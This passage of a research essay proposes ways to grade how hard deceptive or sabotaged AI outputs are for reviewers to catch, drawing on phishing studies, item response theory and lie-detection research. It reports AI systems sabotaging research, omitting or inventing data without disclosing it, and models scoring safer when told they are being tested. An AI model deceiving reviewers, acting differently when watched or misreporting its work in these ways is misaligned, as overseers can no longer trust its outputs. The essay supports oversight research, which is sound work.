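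*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) is based on the kind of repeated responses that item response theory (IRT) needs. Over 15 months, a large company sent the same eight simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees, in largely random order. Employees clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and 32.1% of employees clicked at least once.

These data show some sign of stable differences between people. Two-thirds of the employees saw warnings above the emails, which reduced clicks by about two-thirds, so a comparison with chance has to account for the warnings. If everybody with the same kind of warning had been equally likely to click, about 35% of employees would have clicked at least once and 8% at least twice. The actual figures were 32% and 10%, so clicks were somewhat more concentrated in certain people than chance would produce.

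Even so, the data provide little information about any one person. More than two-thirds of the employees never clicked, and an IRT model would give the same ability estimate to everyone who had the same warning and no clicks. Each email's difficulty could be estimated precisely, because each has nearly 15,000 responses. But there are only eight emails, far too few to estimate weights for 23 cues.

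Repeated exercises also change the people they test. IRT normally treats ability as constant during a test and assumes that, once we know someone's ability, their answer to one item doesn't help predict their answer to the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined how far this holds in 17 phishing campaigns at a research university, where 19,341 employees received an average of about ten emails each. Those who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who had not.

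They attribute most of this persistence to lasting differences between employees, which suits IRT. But they also estimate that a click itself raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points, and the effect was stronger when the two emails used similar persuasion cues. At the university, every click opened a training page, so they could not separate the effect of the click from that of the training. Lain and colleagues could compare clicks with and without training, because only half of their employees saw a training page after falling for an email. The employees who were shown the page clicked 3,593 times in total, and the others clicked 3,087 times. An analyst would therefore need to model each person's earlier clicks and training, or withhold all feedback until the calibration is over.

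Unread mail is a bigger problem. In the campaigns where Hydari and colleagues had data on opening, employees opened only 35% of the emails. If 60% of people open one email and 15% of those click, while 20% open another and 45% of those click, both emails have a click rate of 9%, but the second is three times as likely to fool someone who opens it. Counting only opened emails would help but would introduce a new bias, because the people who open a given email aren't a random sample of staff.

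Security software can also follow links automatically. At the company Lain and colleagues studied, a program analysed every email that employees reported, partly by following its links. If a trainer's log records these visits as clicks, an email that many people recognise and report could appear to have fooled them.

A team studying AI outputs can avoid some of these problems by giving each reviewer many outputs, confirming that the reviewer opened them and asking for a judgement on every one. But it would have to pay for the reviewers' time, whereas phishing exercises collect data while people do their ordinary work.

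### Telling skill from caution

IRT can't fix the flaw that hit rates and click rates share. On a test containing only bad items, reviewer C, who flags everything, would get the highest ability estimate. In a chapter of the 2004 book *Explanatory Item Response Models*, Wilson and De Boeck use "propensity" as the general term for what a test measures, and they include attitudes and inclinations as well as skills. A reviewer's estimated "ability" may likewise be mostly an inclination to flag items.

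*Phishing IQ tests measure fear, not ability* reports an experiment in which 40 people took phishing quizzes, with the share of fraudulent emails varying from 25% to 100%. The number of emails they called phishing had no detectable correlation with the number that were. An experiment this small could have missed a weak correlation, but a group that was good at spotting phishing should have produced a strong one.

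Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, got more encouraging results from a longer test. They asked 150 psychology students to sort 20 phishing and 20 genuine emails on behalf of a doctoral student. Participants could keep each email, bin it or seek more information, and seeking more information always counted as correct. They handled 73.9% of the phishing emails and 78.1% of the genuine ones correctly. Both scores were fairly consistent across emails, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

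However, scores on the phishing emails and the genuine emails had a correlation of −0.29. Students who did better on one tended to do worse on the other, as they would if some were more suspicious than others. The scoring rule should have pushed the correlation upward, since anyone who often sought more information gained on both halves of the test. Kleitman and colleagues also found that answers to phishing emails formed one cluster and answers to genuine emails formed another, with little connection between them. A model with one ability per person would not fit these data.

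Caution also distorts estimates of item difficulty. In the face identification paper, people decide whether two photographs show the same person. Someone reluctant to say "same" will do well on pairs that show different people and badly on pairs that match. If forensic examiners are more reluctant than students, the same pair can look easier in one group and harder in the other, even if both groups are equally good at telling faces apart. According to the paper, comparisons of difficulty between such groups aren't valid.

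Its IRT model includes a guessing parameter, the minimum success rate that even the least able person can expect on each item. This suits multiple-choice exams, where the chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of options, but it suits reviewers less well because their minimum depends on the person as well as the item. A reviewer who flags 30% of everything at random will catch 30% of undetectable flaws, and one who flags 5% will catch 5%.

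A better approach is to give each reviewer two numbers. Hakim, Ebner and colleagues (2020), in *The Phishing Email Suspicion Test (PEST)*, did something close to this. Ninety-seven students each rated 160 emails, half of them safe, on a four-point scale from "definitely safe" to "definitely suspicious". They classified 62% correctly. Leaving out two smaller terms, the model of each person's ratings was:

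rating = bias + slope × average suspicion score of the email

The bias is the person's general tendency to call emails suspicious, and the slope shows how closely their ratings follow the differences between emails. This method came from research on how people judge loudness and weight. Hakim and colleagues don't present it as IRT, but it separates these two things, which a test of reviewers needs to do.

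The slope is a weak measure of skill because it relies on the average score from the other participants. The least suspicious phishing email averaged 1.46 on the four-point scale, barely above the least suspicious safe email at 1.38. A student who recognized the phishing email and rated it 4 would be right, but the rating would lower that student's slope because the group had been fooled. A test of reviewers should instead compare their answers with the truth, which is possible when the team planted the flaws itself.

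The two smaller terms account for the previous email and the previous rating. Students rated an email as slightly less suspicious after a very suspicious one, and their ratings drifted towards the rating they had just given. A team should therefore shuffle the order of outputs for each reviewer, as Hakim and colleagues did for each student. Otherwise, an output that always follows a very suspicious one will seem harder to detect than it is.

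A test of this kind is worth calibrating only if its results help predict behaviour outside the test. For 84 of the emails, Hakim and colleagues had click rates from an earlier field experiment, in which 158 people who weren't expecting phishing received 21 emails each. Emails that looked more suspicious in the laboratory drew fewer clicks in the field, but the correlation was only −0.22.

Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype, and lower cognition*, made the comparison across people instead of emails. They gave 182 adults a 40-email version of the test and secretly sent each of them 60 simulated phishing emails over 30 days. People who were better at telling phishing from safe emails in the test were less susceptible to the simulated phishing at home, with a correlation of −0.21, which accounts for about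 4% of the variation between people.

Part of the weakness must come from the field measurements. In the experiment behind the first correlation, about 40 people received each email, and 40 of the 84 emails got no clicks. An email that would fool 2% of people has a 45% chance of getting no clicks from 40 recipients. As a result, many emails that differ in difficulty were tied at zero. The measure of susceptibility at home included opening an email, which people can do without being fooled.

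Laboratory ratings seem a poor substitute for field data on phishing. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a review of 45 studies of phishing susceptibility, note that participants in email-sorting tasks may be more careful than usual because they know they're in a study, or less careful because nothing is at stake. The gap between laboratory and field results might be smaller for AI reviewers, who are looking for problems both in the test and on the job, whereas phishing victims are usually thinking about something else. The main difference would be how often problems occur, since half the items in these tests are bad, while very few real outputs may be.

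### Lessons from AI safety benchmarks

Researchers have already applied IRT to AI safety, with AI models taking the test. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 language models on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, answers harmless ones that look harmful, and tells the truth. The researchers removed unanswered items and those that every model passed or every model failed, which left 5,067.

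They found the same confusion between caution and ability. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests on two of the benchmarks tended to do badly on the benchmark of harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. In a separate experiment, they told models that they were being evaluated and should behave with maximum caution. The instruction alone raised the models' estimated ability on harmful requests by a median of 1.69 logits, enough to take an average test-taker from passing half the items of average difficulty to passing 84%. Telling human reviewers to be extra careful could produce the same false gain in ability on a test without sound outputs.

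Their results also bear on which statistical model to use. The Rasch model assumes that all items discriminate equally. Statistical tests rejected that assumption on all eight benchmarks, and estimated discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark. But the Rasch model did better on seven of the eight by one standard criterion, which heavily penalises extra parameters. A team that has far fewer reviewers than Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had AI models may have to settle for the Rasch model, even if it suspects that discrimination differs between items.

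The discrimination estimates were also unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two random halves, fitted the two-parameter model to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on one benchmark and 38% on another. The estimates are unstable because an item may happen to separate a small group perfectly, with every model above some ability passing and every model below it failing. A steeper curve then always fits better, so the discrimination estimate grows without limit. The difficulty estimate can also grow without limit when nearly everyone passes or fails an item.

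They reduced the problem by using priors, assumptions about plausible values that pull extreme estimates back. The 25 items then kept 68% and 76% of their discrimination. That is much better, but each half contained up to 96 models, and very few studies of human reviewers have that many people judging the same outputs.

IRT can also shorten a test. An item gives the most information about people whose chance of success on it is near 50%, so a computer can choose each new item to match its current estimate of the test-taker's ability. On three benchmarks, about ten items chosen this way gave estimates of the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. A shorter test would be useful when reviewers need an hour or more per output. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that even if a short test reproduces a benchmark's scores, the benchmark may not predict safety in deployment,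 and its items may not remain informative for future models.

### How many reviewers a calibration needs

Existing data on human reviewers fall far short of what is needed to estimate difficulty this way. In the study of sabotaged AI research by Shenoy and colleagues, 18 of the 33 flaws were either missed by all of the few auditors who saw them or at least partly caught by all of them. An analyst following the benchmark study's procedure would have to discard those 18, which include the most difficult flaws, the ones an overseer would most want to measure.

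The precision of a calibration depends on the number of reviewers. In the best case, when every reviewer has a 50% chance of catching the flaw, the standard error of a Rasch difficulty is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of reviewers, or about 0.9 logits with five reviewers. If the estimated difficulty is 0, the true value could easily be anywhere between −1.8 and 1.8, so an average reviewer might catch the flaw anywhere from 14% to 86% of the time. A hundred reviewers would reduce the standard error to 0.2.

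The explanatory version needs less data, because outputs that share a feature all help to estimate its weight. It also changes how a team should divide its reviewers' time. Suppose the team can collect 300 judgements and wants to estimate the average difficulty of outputs that share a certain cue, and the difficulty of these outputs has a standard deviation of 0.7 logits. If 25 reviewers judge each of 12 outputs, the standard error of the average is about 0.23. If five reviewers judge each of 60 outputs, it falls to about 0.15. The second plan would leave the difficulty of each output very uncertain, but would better estimate what the cue contributes and therefore give better grades for outputs that nobody has reviewed.

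## Counting cues in deceptive and sabotaged AI outputs

A team needs a list of cues before it can estimate how much each one contributes. The Phish Scale lists 23 cues for phishing emails, and recipients can see almost all of them by reading the message. But much of what gives away a deceptive or sabotaged AI output isn't visible in its text.

### What a reviewer has to do to see a cue

One way to list cues is to sort them by what the reviewer has to do to find them. The table below is an untested proposal covering an answer to a factual question, a code change and a research report.

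| To see the cue, the reviewer must... | Factual answer | Code change | Research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read the output** | An implausible claim | Code with no apparent purpose | A method that doesn't suit the question |
| **Compare its parts** | Two figures that can't both be right | A description that doesn't match the code | A conclusion that the results don't support |
| **Check a source** | A reference that doesn't support the claim | A departure from the specification | A result that appears in the logs but not in the report |
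| **Rerun the work** | A calculation that gives a different total | A failure on new inputs | An experiment that comes out differently |

The lower rows usually take more time and require things a reviewer may not have. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe two obstacles for people who rate AI behaviour. Raters may not have access to everything the system did, and even with full access they may not be able to judge the feature that matters, such as whether a proof is correct. In Lang and Forré's model, ratings therefore depend on the features evaluators believe are present, whether or not they are. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it.

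Which row a cue belongs in depends on the reviewer. An engineer may see that a claim about seals is implausible just by reading it, while a manager would have to look it up.

A few cues in phishing emails are slower to check, such as a link's real destination, which the reader can see only by hovering over the link or opening it. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes on the Phish(er)*, tracked the eyes of 78 people as they worked through a simulated inbox without knowing that it contained phishing. They rarely hovered over links. Some looked at the real address once the page had opened, but there was no evidence that this protected them. Looking at the sender's address made people less likely to be fooled, but looking at a link's visible text made them more likely to be. Readers can apparently find a cue and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

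### When the cue is something missing

The decisive cue in the pump summary is that something is missing, so the text doesn't look odd. If the summary mentioned twelve tests but gave results for only eleven, the manager could notice the gap by comparing the numbers. Without that mismatch, the manager would have to check the full report, and nothing in the summary suggests a reason to do so.

Missing information is awkward to count because it has no location in the text. A grader can identify it only by comparing the output with a list of what the output should contain, such as any test that the pump failed. Ideally, the grader writes that list before reading the output.

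AI research systems already leave out important information. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two such systems a classification task and deliberately mislabelled some of the test data. If 30% of the test labels are wrong, even a program that has learned the correct rule should score only about 70%. In several runs, the systems used only part of the data or made up their own, and they did not always disclose this in their papers. Luo and colleagues attribute the behaviour to internal scoring that favoured getting good results quickly, so it is probably closer to honest error than to sabotage.

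Some of these runs left a cue that a reader could find by comparing numbers. Three reported a score of 100% on tests where the ceiling was 70% or 80%. Another used made-up data but reported 66%, below its ceiling of 70%, and its paper didn't mention the substitution, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect anything. Luo and colleagues also had a language model check the systems' work for several kinds of flaw. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

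### Weak cues and wrong cues

A cue makes deception easier to detect only if it is associated with deception and reviewers respond to it. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed in 1952, measures both. A cue's validity is its correlation with actual deception, and its utilisation is its correlation with people's judgements of deception. For example, liars tend to give fewer details than truth-tellers (a correlation of −0.20), and judges tend to suspect people who give fewer details (−0.37). Judges therefore use this cue in the right direction, but more heavily than its validity warrants.

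When there are several cues, an analyst can combine them to predict who is lying, then combine the same cues to predict whom the judges will suspect. In its simplest form, the model says:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lies) × (how well cues predict judgements) × match

All four quantities are correlations. The match is the correlation between the two sets of predictions, and it is high when judges give the cues roughly the right relative weights.

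People are generally poor lie detectors. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which combined results from 24,483 judges, found that they were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to ask whether people rely on the wrong cues or whether the right cues are too weak to help much. Their answer comes from pooling many studies:

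0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The biggest constraint on accuracy is that lies are hard to predict from behaviour, even when a statistician combines the cues (0.36). In lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement, the equivalent figure averages 0.80. If lies were that predictable and nothing else changed, accuracy would rise from 0.21 to 0.47. Wrong cues seem to be a smaller problem, because raising the match from 0.93 to a perfect 1 would increase accuracy only to 0.23.

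The match is less certain than the equation makes it look. Hartwig and Bond calculated it from the other three numbers rather than measuring it directly. They assumed that the variation in lying and the variation in judgements left unexplained by the cues are unrelated. If the two are slightly correlated, as they are in other fields, the match falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. But a more direct comparison supports the match. Across 57 cues, better signs of lying tended to arouse more suspicion (a correlation of 0.59), and there was no clear case of people taking a sign of lying as a sign of honesty, or the reverse. However, *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, a study of a card game, found that players relied too little on the available statistics and too much on their own behaviour, so the match may not hold in every setting.

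If reviewers rely on the wrong cues, a count of valid cues will overstate how easy outputs are to detect, but training might help. If the cues are weak, a grader will learn little from counting them, and training won't help much either. Hartwig and Bond recommend making the cues stronger instead. In one study they describe, interviewers asked people to tell their story in reverse order, which made liars easier to recognise. Requiring an AI system to provide its logs and code could have a similar effect.

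Deceptive AI outputs can be easier to detect than spoken lies because reviewers can often check them against other evidence. Fidgeting is not a reliable sign of a lie, but a failed test that appears in the report and not in the summary proves that the summary is incomplete, though not that the omission was deliberate. Weak cues are probably a problem mostly in the top row of the table. In the lower rows, the cues can be close to conclusive, but reviewers may never get to them.

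Hartwig and Bond also found that people don't know which cues they use. Surveys around the world find that people associate lying with averted eyes, but eye contact correlated only weakly with their actual judgements of who was lying (−0.15). How competent the speaker seemed correlated much more strongly (−0.59). Asking reviewers what tipped them off is therefore a poor way to find out which cues they use. It's better to vary the cues and see which outputs reviewers flag.

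### Features people use to spot machine-made content

Recent studies of machine-made content show that surface features can be unreliable cues. Most of these studies are about identifying what a machine produced rather than detecting deception, but reviewers looking for deception see many of the same features.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered false answers from language models. Of these, 58% named poor content quality as the main sign. Another 14% of participants weren't sure whether they had encountered any, and one said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". People can only describe the false answers they caught, so a list of cues based on their accounts will leave out those that might have exposed well-written false answers.

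*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) lists cues from earlier research that people use to identify machine-written text. It notes that expressions of uncertainty aren't consistently reliable, and that specific details can mislead people. Cues for identifying AI-generated images can also be unreliable. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that 68.6% of human participants relied on a painting-like appearance, but this had no clear relationship with success. Participants who looked for oddities in the eyes or in any writing in the image did worse than those who didn't.

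Judges may also respond to features that nobody has listed. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot's help and warned half of them that a detection tool would scan their work. Judges saw one piece from each group and picked the one they thought a human had written, not knowing that both writers had used AI. They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons, even though the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature that Tabach measured. The result is highly significant if the comparisons are independent, but they all involve the same 21 writers, so one or two unusually natural pieces from the warned group could have produced it.

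AI reviewers may misread cues in a way that human reviewers rarely do. *Represented but misread* (2026) applied the lens model to language models that judged who had written short chat messages. In four of the models, the match between how they read the cues and what the cues indicated was between −0.49 and −0.61, so they tended to treat the signs of one kind of author as signs of the other. A fifth model scored +0.37. Hartwig and Bond found almost no sign of this problem in people. The models also judged whether reviews were truthful, and all of them trusted long, detailed reviews, although length and detail had almost no correlation with the truth (0.03). They ignored the best single cue, the use of first-person pronouns (−0.33).

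Detail is one of the better signs of honesty when people describe their experiences, but it was useless for these reviews. It may be just as useless for AI outputs, since a language model can produce plausible detail about almost anything. Graders therefore have to estimate a cue's validity from the kind of output being checked, and its utilisation from the kind of reviewer checking it. A scale that works for human reviewers may rank difficulty incorrectly for AI reviewers.

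### Plain, weighted and timed counts

A plain count treats all cues as equal and ignores how long they take to find. The invented examples below show how much this can matter. The reviewer has ten minutes for each output and reads one page every two minutes, starting at a random page.

| Output | Cues | Chance that a cue, once reached, prompts a flag | Weighted count | Weighted count in ten minutes | Chance of detection |
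|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-page answer with a flat contradiction | 1 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Five-page answer with trivial oddities | 10 | 3% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 40-page research report | 8 | 30% | 2.4 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Pump summary, checked against the 120-page report | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 4% |

The weighted count is the number of cues times the chance that each prompts a flag. The next column is this count times the share of the material the reviewer can cover in ten minutes, which is all of the five-page answers, an eighth of the research report and one twenty-fourth of the pump report. The chance of detection is the chance that at least one cue prompts a flag, which is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%, for the ten oddities.

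Reviewers catch the contradiction 16 times as often as the leak missing from the pump summary, but the plain count rates the two as equally hard to detect. It also rates the answer with ten oddities as the easiest. The weighted count corrects the comparison between the contradiction and the oddities, but it makes the 40-page report look easiest because it includes all of that report's cues, most of which are on pages the reviewer never reaches. Only the timed count matches the order of detection. It had to match here because both columns come from the same assumptions, but the example shows how much the methods can differ.

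Real reviewers don't start at random. A manager who suspects that something is missing might go straight to the test results and find the leak in three minutes. A team would need to time reviewers at work to find out how long they take to reach each kind of cue, and the times would depend on whether the reviewers had any reason to look.

None of these counts is adjusted for the oddities that honest outputs can also contain. Shenoy and colleagues note that errors, dead ends and questionable choices look suspicious in honest research too, and their auditors gave the honest experiments a median 40% chance of being sabotaged. If a system's honest answers typically contain nine trivial oddities, an answer with ten will hardly stand out. Graders should count the same cues in a sample of honest outputs and give little weight to those that are equally common there.

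An output can also contain several flaws, and the cues to one may not help overseers find the others. All five auditors of one sabotaged experiment at least partly identified the same major flaw, but none found the other two major ones. Counting cues for each flaw therefore makes more sense than counting them for the whole output.

### Choosing the weights

Longer lists of cues haven't worked better in deception research. In 59 samples that Hartwig and Bond examined, researchers used between two and 38 cues to predict who was lying. The number of cues had almost no correlation (0.03) with how well the prediction worked. Since this is the number of cues the researchers measured, not the number a particular lie contained, the result is evidence against long checklists more than against the idea that extra cues make a lie easier to catch.

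In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (2023), Verschuere, Lin and colleagues told people to ignore every cue but one. Participants who judged statements only by how detailed they were got 59% right in one experiment and 66% in another, compared with 54% and 59% for those who used four cues, including detail. But in a separate experiment, people who relied only on averted eyes could barely tell lies from truths.

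The advantage of a single cue looks smaller in a replication by Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*. Among 549 participants, those with one cue and an explicit rule for turning it into a verdict got 67% right, against 64.2% for those with four cues. Without the rule, people who used one cue got only 62.4% right, so the rule may have mattered as much as the choice of cue. Relying on one cue would be risky for AI outputs anyway, because a factual answer and a code change can go wrong in very different ways.

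Weights estimated from data can also mislead if there are too many of them. According to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*, the psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues found that a combination of facial expressions and word choices could predict with 90% accuracy whether an appeal was truthful, but it didn't hold up on new cases. *Lessons From Pinocchio* argues that small studies and selective publication may have greatly exaggerated the strength of many cues to deception.

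A reasonable compromise would be to start with one weight for each row of the table of cue types. With 60 graded outputs, that gives 15 outputs per weight, compared with fewer than three if 23 cues were weighted separately. The team could then split a row if its cues behaved very differently, and check the new weights on outputs it hadn't used to estimate them.

### Time and attention

A team can't adjust cue counts for review time simply by dividing by the number of minutes, because it can't assume that reviewers who take longer will find more cues. Di Nocera, Arciulo and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Suspicion*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they judged 106 emails, with up to 30 seconds for each. People spent an average of 11.8 seconds on the phishing emails they caught and 15.0 seconds on those they missed. The extra time didn't necessarily cause the misses, since people probably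 spend longer on emails that are harder to judge.

Detection also seemed to depend on where people looked. Di Nocera and colleagues measured how evenly each person's gaze was spread over the email, where 1 is a random pattern. The average was 1.03 (slightly more spread out than chance) when people caught a phishing email and 0.95 (more clustered) when they wrongly suspected a genuine one. In the second case they may have fixed on one odd feature and neglected the rest, though the differences are small and the study can't show whether the gaze pattern or the judgment came first. People also looked at the body of an email about six times as often as at the sender's address, so two cues in the same message can get very different amounts of attention.

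The 32 phishing emails in this study had one to eight types of cue, with four emails at each level. Di Nocera and colleagues compared correct answers with incorrect ones, but the same design could show directly whether people catch emails with more cues more often. For AI outputs, a team could separately vary the number of cues and the table row they come from, to see whether three cues that require checking a source help a reviewer as much as one visible on the page.

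## How well an output fits what its reviewer expects

The strongest cues often lie in sources that a reviewer has no obvious reason to open. Whether the reviewer checks at all may depend largely on contextual fit, the counterpart of the Phish Scale's premise alignment.

### One address, two readings

The Phish Scale gives alignment more weight than cues because of what NIST staff said about three simulated phishing emails in 2016. Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018), in *User Context*, surveyed people in a unit of about 70, both those who had clicked and those who hadn't. One email, about an unpaid invoice, came from a nist.gov address. An employee whose job included paying invoices took the address as a sign that the sender worked in finance, and opened the attachment. A colleague who didn't usually get invoices thought it strange that one came from inside NIST, so no fixed weight for the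 address could be right for both of them.

The people who didn't click had often checked something. Several searched the staff directory for Jill Preston, the supposed sender, and didn't find her. Others noticed that the message light on their phone was off when an email announced a new voicemail. One person calculated that the sales tax on a fake order was higher than Maryland's 6%. People who clicked reported no such checks on the emails, but they were capable of checking. After the invoice exercise, three participants phoned the researchers to ask whether the survey was another phish, explaining that they had just been caught.

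Fit therefore seems to affect which cues reviewers find. They usually find the conclusive ones by comparing and looking things up, which they do when the story doesn't match their work. If it does match, they stop at what is visible on the page.

Knowing the work can also help people recognize that a plausible story is false. The email was as relevant to one employee, who managed projects and handled their invoices, as to anyone in the unit. But this employee didn't open the attachment, because the invoice number didn't match the series those projects used and real invoices never came as zip files.

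The evidence is thin. Greene and colleagues had survey answers from only 22 people who clicked and 58 who didn't, and a single researcher coded the comments. Respondents explained their decisions afterwards, and people are often wrong about which cues they used, as Hartwig and Bond found for lie detection. The survey also didn't measure the effects of cues and fit separately, so the claim that fit matters more is an interpretation. It is consistent with the results of NIST's seven exercises, where alignment distinguished high click rates from low ones better than cue counts did.

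### Carrying over the five elements

Each of the five elements in NIST's alignment formula has a possible equivalent for AI outputs, but nobody appears to have tested any of these equivalents, and some of the elements don't transfer.

One element, whether the work takes its usual form, still applies to AI outputs, though it will rarely distinguish one output from another. A phishing email has to imitate a workplace process, whereas an AI summary normally comes from the real one, so most outputs will look exactly as they should. The element matters when an output departs from the usual form, for example if a system that always includes a table of test results leaves it out. To notice this, a grader would need to compare the output with recent ones from the same system.

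Relevance to the reviewer's task is a poor measure of how hard deception is to detect. It matters for phishing because people ignore messages that have nothing to do with them, but reviewers read whatever they are assigned, so nearly every output would get the top score. Where relevance does vary, it may make deception easier to detect, since someone who works with pump seals every day is more likely to ask how the seals coped with heat. It's better to leave relevance out and record the reviewer's expertise separately.

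Agreement with current events needs to be redefined as agreement with expected results, which makes it the most important of the five. The grader should rate the false belief that the output encourages, not the whole page. In the pump summary, that belief is that the pump passed every test. The grader already knows about the leak, so it's better to ask people in similar jobs, before they see any summary, how many of the twelve tests they expect such a pump to pass.

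A phishing target's concern about not clicking corresponds to a reviewer's concern about rejecting or delaying an output. NIST staff who clicked worried about missing a payment or seeming unresponsive, while those who didn't click worried about malware. A manager who questions the pump summary might have to spend a day on the full report or might miss the supplier's deadline. But the consequences are the same when the summary is sound, so they make the manager slower to flag anything, good or bad. This factor therefore belongs with the conditions of review, unless rejecting some outputs in a test has much worse consequences than rejecting others.

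Prior warning or training also doesn't work as a part of fit. It's better to record it separately, as with the Phish Scale's training element, and to include the wording of any warning, because reviewers learn what to look for from "Some of these summaries leave out failed tests" but not from "be careful".

### Scoring an expert and a newcomer

The table applies all five elements to the pump summary using NIST's method, with invented scores from 0 to 8. The manager started last week. The engineer has read dozens of these summaries and knows that this type of seal often performs poorly in heat, but hasn't seen the test report.

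| | Experienced engineer | New manager |
|---|---|---|
| Usual form of the work | 8 | 2 |
| Relevance to the task | 8 | 8 |
| Agreement with expected results | 2 | 0 |
| Cost of rejecting or delaying | 4 | 6 |
| Warning or training (subtracted) | 4 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18 (strong)** | **16 (medium)** |

The deception is almost certainly harder for the manager to detect than for the engineer, but NIST's cut-offs give the opposite result because they rate it a better fit for the engineer. The manager gets 2 for form and 0 for results because someone in their first week has hardly any expectations for the summary to match. The Phish Scale gives the same low score to an email that contradicts people's expectations and to one about which they have no expectations, but only a contradiction can make them suspicious.

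A better rule would be to score an output by how little it conflicts with what the reviewer expects, from 0 for a flat contradiction to 8 for no conflict. On the two remaining elements, the summary scores 8 for form and 2 for results with the engineer, an average of 5, and 8 for both with the manager. In the invented model used earlier to predict difficulty from features, where each point of fit added 0.25 and the summary had one cue, this gives a difficulty of 1.35 for the engineer and 2.1 for the manager. If both had average ability, the engineer would catch the omission 21% of the time and the manager 11%. The engineer's general skill would widen the gap, but it should enter the model only as ability, because lowering the fit score further would count the same expertise twice.

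The rule assumes that unfamiliar things don't arouse suspicion, which isn't always true. In the NIST survey, one person avoided the voicemail email because they had never seen one like it. Another clicked on it because unfamiliar emails were common at work and rarely a problem. A new manager might react either way, so a team should test newcomers before relying on that 8.

### True surprises and false confirmations

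How well an output fits its reviewer's expectations does not necessarily indicate whether it is honest. Suppose one summary truthfully reports that a pump lasted three times as long as its makers promised, and another falsely reports the clean record the reviewer expected. A reviewer who judges by fit will flag the true summary and accept the false one.

Suppose a reviewer reads 50 bad summaries and 50 sound ones, and 40 of each report what the reviewer expected. If the reviewer flags only the surprising ones, they will flag ten bad summaries and ten sound ones, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate will both be 20%. That is no better than guessing, even though fit with expectations perfectly predicts which bad summaries get through. If 45 of the bad summaries matched expectations, as they might if they were written to avoid attention, the reviewer would flag five bad ones and ten sound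 ones, which is worse than guessing.

A team can miss this problem if it chooses the wrong test items. If every sound summary in the test reports an expected result and half the bad ones report surprises, a reviewer who flags only surprises will catch half the bad summaries with no false alarms and look skilled. The test needs expected and surprising results among both the sound and the bad outputs.

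Using fit scores to decide which outputs to check would also be a mistake, because the team would spend its time on surprising results, many of them true, and skip the deceptive outputs that its reviewers are most likely to miss.

### Expertise and time

Subject knowledge and experience with liars are different kinds of expertise. *ALIED* (Street, 2015) describes research in which people became better at detecting lies about a crime once they knew details such as where it had happened and what had been stolen. Expecting lies, as police officers tend to, mostly biases people towards judging that others are lying, whether or not they are. A team reviewing AI outputs should therefore record what its reviewers know about the subject as well as how many outputs they have reviewed.

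The effects of practice and time are hard to separate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind fact-checking study, people recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Those working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the last. Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice. However, raters with and without help averaged about 13 sentences an hour in the last round, compared with 25 in the first, so part of the gain may have come from taking longer. Either way, a difficulty grade based on the first round would have been too high for the last. The cause still affects the remedy, because a team can give new reviewers more time immediately, while practice takes months.

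### When deception is rare

People miss a larger share of email attacks when attacks are rare. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. They call this a "prevalence paradox", because the better an automatic filter works, the rarer attacks become, and the more likely people are to miss those that remain. Automated checks on AI outputs could have the same effect on the people who review the outputs that remain.

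Trust in the filter may make this worse. At NIST, people who clicked on phishing emails tended to express great confidence in the institute's security systems, while those who didn't click often said that some will always get through.

Research on how rarity affects vigilance is mixed. Steves and colleagues cite experiments by Levari and others in which people widened their idea of a threat as threats became rarer, and began to see neutral faces as threatening. Those experiments didn't involve phishing, but they suggest that reviewers who rarely meet a deceptive output might start flagging harmless oddities instead of becoming less vigilant. Recording false alarms as well as misses would show which is happening.

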